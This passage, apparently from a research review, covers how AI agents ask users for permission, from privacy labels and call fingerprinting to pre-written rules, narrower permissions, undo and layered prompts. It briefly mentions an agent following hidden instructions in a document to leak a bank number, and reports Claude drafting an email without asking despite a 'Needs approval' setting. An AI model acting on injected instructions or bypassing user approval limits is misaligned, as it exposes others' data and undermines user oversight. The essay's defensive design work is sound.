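These rates are far higher than the roughly one in ten for tools and skills, but they don't show that app developers are less honest. Apple asks developers about 32 kinds of data and the purposes of each, so they have many chances to make a mistake. Tool makers have no such checklist and can leave their descriptions vague.

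Many developers also don't know what their own apps send. Apps often include ready-made code from other companies, for example to show adverts or measure use. Xiao and colleagues examined the advice that 18 of these suppliers gave developers on filling in Apple's label, and found it incomplete, wrong or vague in 14 cases. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found that some Android developers made the opposite error and declared more data collection than they needed to.

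A false label can have legal consequences. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s App Privacy Disclosure Regime Risks FTC, Legal Scrutiny* (2021) warned that developers could face class actions or investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But Silva and colleagues say that enforcement typically starts with a user's complaint, and few users can see what data leaves their phone.

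Reporting errors to those responsible had a limited effect too. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to Apple, which reproduced them. They also found contact details for 119 of the 188 apps with problems. They received ten replies, and two developers agreed to improve their disclosures. The researchers consider self-reporting inadequate and want Apple to check running apps automatically and penalise repeated violations.

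### Tying the signal to the action

A phone's permissions limit what an app can do, so an app without camera permission can't take a picture. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) points out that a privacy label doesn't affect what the app does when it runs. An action signal doesn't affect what an agent does either, unless designers connect the signal to the action.

They could start by having the application write the signal from the exact call, then cancel the user's approval if the call changes. For Ana's email, this might work as follows:

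1. The agent prepares the call, including the address, message and attachment.
2. The application writes the signal from those details, without using the agent's summary or the toolmaker's description.
3. When Ana presses "allow", the application calculates a fingerprint of the call. This is a short code that comes out differently if any detail changes, including the contents of the file.
4. Just before sending, it calculates the fingerprint again.
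5. If the two codes differ, the approval no longer counts and Ana gets a new prompt.

Without a check of this kind, the agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved. Designers still have to decide which details the check should include. If a new time stamp cancels the approval, Ana will have to answer the same question twice. If the fingerprint covers only the file's name, it won't reveal a change to the second sheet.

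Even a signal based on the exact call can't show what the tool does next. With the PDF converter, Ana would see that the agent was passing a file to a tool marked "local", but not that the tool would upload it. An application could prevent the upload by running the tool without internet access, so the tool would have to work locally, as its maker had declared.

Skills mostly lack this protection. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the permissions field in the standard format restricts nothing, so a skill can access far more than it lists. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a fuller declaration that software would enforce while the skill runs.

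The Vision Pro audit offers some evidence that technical limits can work where labels don't. The headset's operating system handles eye tracking, hand tracking and cameras, and gives apps little direct access to them. Xiong and colleagues found 3,452 disclosure violations, but only 46 involved data specific to the headset, and none of those included raw sensor measurements. A longer test might have found some that did, and apps may have had little use for such data.

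Enforcing declarations also changes the mistakes people make. *Beyond Maliciousness* notes that on systems that enforce permissions, such as Android, studies have repeatedly found developers requesting more permissions than they needed. A toolmaker worried that the tool might stop working could likewise declare every kind of access. Ana's signal would then be true, but would warn her about things the tool never does.

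Penalties could discourage careless and dishonest labels, but only if someone checks the labels. Suppose a false label earns a company €10,000 and auditors catch one in 100. The fine would have to exceed €1 million for the company to expect to lose money by lying. If auditors caught half of the false labels, a fine of just over €20,000 would be enough. Automatic recording of calls could therefore discourage false labels more than very large fines would. Penalties might also push developers to demand better information from the companies whose code they use, or to declare too much.

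With all these measures in place, Ana could be confident that the agent would send this exact file only to her landlord, but the file would still contain Ben's bank details.

### Why nobody can verify the purpose

None of these measures can establish why an agent acts. Suppose one agent sends the spreadsheet to show what the flat costs to heat, and another sends it because it is following hidden instructions in a document to expose Ben's account number. If the address, message and file are the same, the calls have the same fingerprint and a recorder stores the same entry for both. Earlier steps might reveal the hidden instructions, but they can't prove that the agent acted on them.

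App auditors have a similar problem. Apple's labels cover why an app collects data, but the same device identifier can be used for advertising, for analytics, or to make the app work. Xiong and colleagues could record the identifier as it left the headset, but they had to use a program that guesses the purpose from information about the app and its network traffic. Even the kind of data was open to dispute. Four of the developers who replied disagreed with the researchers' classifications or the data flows they reported.

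The agent can tell Ana its purpose, but she cannot independently confirm it. Software can check whether the email respects the terms on which Ben shared his account number only if he or Ana wrote those terms down. Otherwise, it has nothing to compare the email with.

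## What should accompany or replace a short signal?

Ana could write Ben's terms into her agent's settings as a rule, such as "never send Ben's bank details to anyone". She would then not have to judge each email as it comes. Other designs also change what the user has to do, or when, and each reduces what a short signal has to do.

| Design | What it asks of the user | Job left to a short signal |
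|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Read the whole plan before the agent starts | Marking a step that wasn't in the plan |
| Rules written in advance | Predict which future actions should go ahead | Sorting out urgent actions that no rule settles |
| Narrower choices than "allow" or "deny" | Decide how far a permission should reach | Showing which limit the next action crosses |
| Delay or undo | Step in if something looks wrong | Marking actions that nobody can undo |
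| A symbol that opens into details | Read further when there is a reason to | Pointing to the detail that needs reading |

### What products already offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 59 research papers with the public documentation of 21 agent products, as of April. Sixteen products let users limit what the agent can reach, for example to certain folders. Fifteen ask for approval during a task, and 14 accept rules. None lets users label where data came from and how far to trust it, although eight of the papers deal with such labels. A similar label might have helped Ben, because it could have stayed with his account number as the number moved from his chat with Ana to the spreadsheet.

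Some of these controls are weaker than they look. Users often write rules in plain language in a file that the model reads, but nothing forces the model to follow them. Limits also tend to widen as users click "always allow", and only two of the 21 products had any way to narrow them again.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research proposals and tried five commercial agents in May and June. The agents mostly either asked the user repeatedly or let a language model decide, with little in between. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop tasks, they found no setting to withdraw a session's access to a folder and could do so only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

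The research proposals had a similar gap. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

These are snapshots of products that change quickly. Wang and colleagues found that all 21 products kept people involved in security decisions, but Anthropic has since removed most approval prompts from Claude Code by default.

### Reviewing a plan, or each step of it

A plan lets the user make one decision instead of dozens. It also shows how the steps fit together, which a prompt about a single action can't do. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions.

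But a plan can look sensible and still be wrong. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. Ana's agent might propose to find the household bills, attach them to an email and send it to her landlord. She would be right to approve this, because the agent writes the plan before anyone has opened the second sheet.

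Plans also change midway. If the landlord's inbox rejected the attachment, the agent might upload the spreadsheet to a file-sharing site and send a link, which Ana never approved. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the user's limits stay in place when an agent changes its plan. *AC4A* (2026) describes software that can work out which permissions a plan requires and let the user review them. The upload would fall outside those permissions, and a short signal such as "NOT IN PLAN · UPLOAD FILE" could show Ana where to look.

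Sabouri and colleagues went further by building Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that lets people review its work as it happens. Pista pauses after each important step, explains it and shows the formula behind it. The user can ask questions or correct just that step. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original, so people can compare the two.

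Sixteen people, aged 21 to 31 and mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Average result | With Pista | With the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Length of each instruction | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points covered when explaining what the agent did | 4.4 | 2.9 |

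People understood the agent's work better with Pista and could correct it with shorter instructions. The finished spreadsheets were hardly better, though, and the difference in the number of problems people found was small enough to be due to chance. Pista had also pointed out some of those problems. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result. One said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which could be a problem if the explanations were wrong.

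In an earlier trial, eight people found very small steps disruptive and large ones hard to check. They also felt overwhelmed when the software highlighted every cell that had changed. Pista therefore pauses only when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a decision that affects later steps. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula once. An agent about to send the same attachment to 40 people could likewise show one signal with the list of recipients.

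Step-by-step review wouldn't suit most errands, because Ana would have to stay and watch. It would have helped with her email only if one of the steps had shown the second sheet.

### Rules written in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tests whether people can avoid repeated prompts by setting permissions in advance. Its author, Ting Yan, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

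Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The rest began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and using private information.

| | Approved each action | Had an automated reviewer | Wrote rules |
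|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap with the automated reviewer was less certain, and writing rules didn't reliably save time over approving each action. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, but the gap was slightly larger among those originally assigned at random.

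People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They were asked about 199 actions that went beyond the task and approved 133 of them. Only 15 such actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

People who chose "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, so those who did see them may have been more willing to say yes. That can't explain the whole result, because across all actions beyond the task, with or without a prompt, 60% went ahead for people with rules, compared with 40% for people who approved each action.

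The experiment can't show why. People may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the worst actions, which would be another form of false reassurance. Stated preferences were also a poor guide to behaviour. People approved the action in 24 of the 56 cases where they were asked about something they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

Rules have to cover cases their author hasn't thought of. Broad categories make this harder, because "sending" includes both the messages Ana wants and the ones she doesn't. The "never" rules in Yan's study blocked 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests software could propose narrower rules based on a user's past decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. But "always allow emails to my landlord" would have let the agent send Ben's details without asking Ana.

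"Never send Ben's bank details" would work better, but Ana would have to remember that she has them. "Ask me before sending anyone else's financial data" doesn't rely on her memory, but the software must recognise such data. In a separate test, a language model that Yan used to sort tools into categories would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

Software can also help people write rules. With *AC4A*, a user can ask in ordinary words for the agent to have access to the July calendar, then check and edit the permission that the software drafts. But permissions can overlap, so deleting one doesn't end the access if another still covers it.

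With rules in place, a short signal would only need to mark the cases the rules don't settle. If "ask" is still the usual choice, the signal also has to show which of those cases are urgent, or Ana will again be approving a long row of similar prompts.

### Narrower choices than "allow" or "deny"

An "always allow" button for an email tool covers every future recipient and attachment. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, software that offers narrower permissions. When an agent wants to email a financial report, for example, the user can limit which files it may attach and who may receive them. Anything outside those limits brings up a new prompt.

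The researchers tested ConLeash with 16 people recruited through university departments and LinkedIn. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. Four of the six tasks included actions that went beyond the request, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

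People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. The ConLeash permissions all had limits, whereas the ordinary ones covered everything the tool could do. ConLeash also let 41.9% of the agent's calls proceed because they fell within limits the person had already set. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

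These results show that people will use narrower choices when they have them. We can't tell whether people were safer, because Li and colleagues don't report how many harmful requests participants refused.

In three further tasks, participants wrote their own limits in plain language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits by blocking the action itself. The three failures involved vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos".

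The software has practical limits too. It used a language model to classify each call, which took 4.7 seconds on average, although doing some of this work in advance would make it faster. It also couldn't handle a permission that lasts only for today.

With narrower choices, a signal could show Ana what has changed since she last gave permission, for example "NEW RECIPIENT". This would not have stopped her email if she had already allowed the agent to send files from her bills folder to her landlord. That permission is sensible and limited, but it covers the spreadsheet, so Ana wouldn't have seen a prompt. The permission would also need to limit what the files contain.

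### Delay and undo

An agent can also act without asking and leave the user some time to object. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by an undo button. Some email programs have an "undo send" button, which holds the message for a few seconds before sending it.

With a countdown, the agent sends Ana's email unless she stops it in time, whereas an approval prompt holds the email until she answers. Suppose she sees half her notifications within five minutes and recognises 45% of harmful emails when she reads about them. A five-minute countdown would then stop about 23% of harmful emails, half as many as an approval prompt. The countdown could still stop more if constant prompts had made her less attentive.

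Undoing an action afterwards can be hard when someone else has since changed the same file. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit text files, added a later change by someone else, and then restored the saved originals. This erased the other person's work in all eight tests. Merging the versions preserved it when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both changes affected the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

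The same action can also be reversible in one place but not in another. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in an editor with formatting. A fixed "can undo" symbol for "close tab" would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Few agents have an undo function. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep memories over time and found that only 27 included any way to roll back a mistake. Even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

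*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that shows which steps the software can restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. An agent can't take back a mistaken message, for example. If it sent Ben's account number to Ana's landlord, it could only send another message asking the landlord to delete it.

A short signal works well for marking actions that can't be undone, as long as it doesn't mark too many. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 203 of 536 tools change something or have another external effect, and 115 of those are in the most severe class, "irreversible". That class includes emails to outsiders, so the symbol would appear too often without a second condition, such as whether the action involves somebody else's data.

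### A layered display for Ana's email

In a layered display, a short signal prompts the user to look, and the details are one tap away. There is some evidence that layers make an agent's records easier to use. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows the same run as a feed of activities, a timeline, a list of commands and a technical log. Eight people using it answered questions about finished runs in an average of 90 seconds each, compared with 145 seconds using an ordinary dashboard. Their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

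They were looking up facts and had guidance on where to find them, which is easier than noticing an unexpected problem. Even 90 seconds is also far longer than people usually spend on an approval prompt. Ana therefore needs the important fact on the first screen:

> **SOMEONE ELSE'S DATA** (beside a symbol of two people)
>
> Send bills.xlsx, which has Ben's bank details on its second sheet, to your landlord?
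>
> *Show the details*
>
> **Send without the second sheet** · **Send anyway** · **Cancel**

The symbol marks this email as different from the routine ones, and its caption explains it so that Ana doesn't have to learn it first. The sentence names the file, the recipient and the data. The link opens the second sheet at Ben's account number and shows the chat message in which he sent it.

To produce this display, the application would:

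1. Hold the email and open every sheet of the attachment.
2. Look for sensitive details, such as account numbers.
3. Search the messages and contacts that Ana has let it use, to find out whose they are.
4. Write the sentence from that email, with a fingerprint check in case anything changes before sending.

If Ana chose to leave out the second sheet, the application would make a copy and replace any formulas that depend on that sheet with their current results. Without this replacement, the heating costs on the first sheet might turn into error messages.

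Nobody has tested this display as a whole, but some studies come close to parts of it.

| Part | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol with a caption | In the California privacy tests, people needed words to interpret the most successful icon | Whether people understand this symbol, and still notice it after months |
| Sentence | Hossain and colleagues found the fewest unsafe approvals with a similar statement, though its advantage over a full log was uncertain | A sentence about an affected person's data |
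| Link to the evidence | Zhao and colleagues found faster and more accurate answers with layered records | Whether people open the link before deciding |
| "Send without the second sheet" | Li and colleagues found that people use narrower permissions when they have them | Whether people choose a safer version of an action |
| Finding Ben's details | Hossain and colleagues' monitor recognised most violations of a user's instructions | Whether software can tell whose account number it has found |

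The link may get little use. Only six of the 16 people in the spreadsheet study used Pista's view of the underlying formulas, even though the study was about Pista. The sentence therefore has to be enough for someone who reads nothing else.

That makes a wrong sentence dangerous. If the software incorrectly labeled the account as Ana's own, she would have less reason to check than if it had shown her only the file name. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could lead people to rely on it too much, and they propose testing whether people catch errors inserted on purpose. They also recommend showing when evidence is missing. If the application couldn't open the second sheet, the display should show that.

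An application could keep the display rare by showing it only for details, such as bank accounts, health records and identity documents, that the recipient doesn't appear to have already. Ana's other emails could go out after a short delay, with a plain line naming the file and the recipient.

Ben still wouldn't see any of this. A fourth button, "Ask Ben first", could send him a short message and hold the email until he replied or Ana chose another option. He would have a say before his details were sent, but only if Ana pressed the button.
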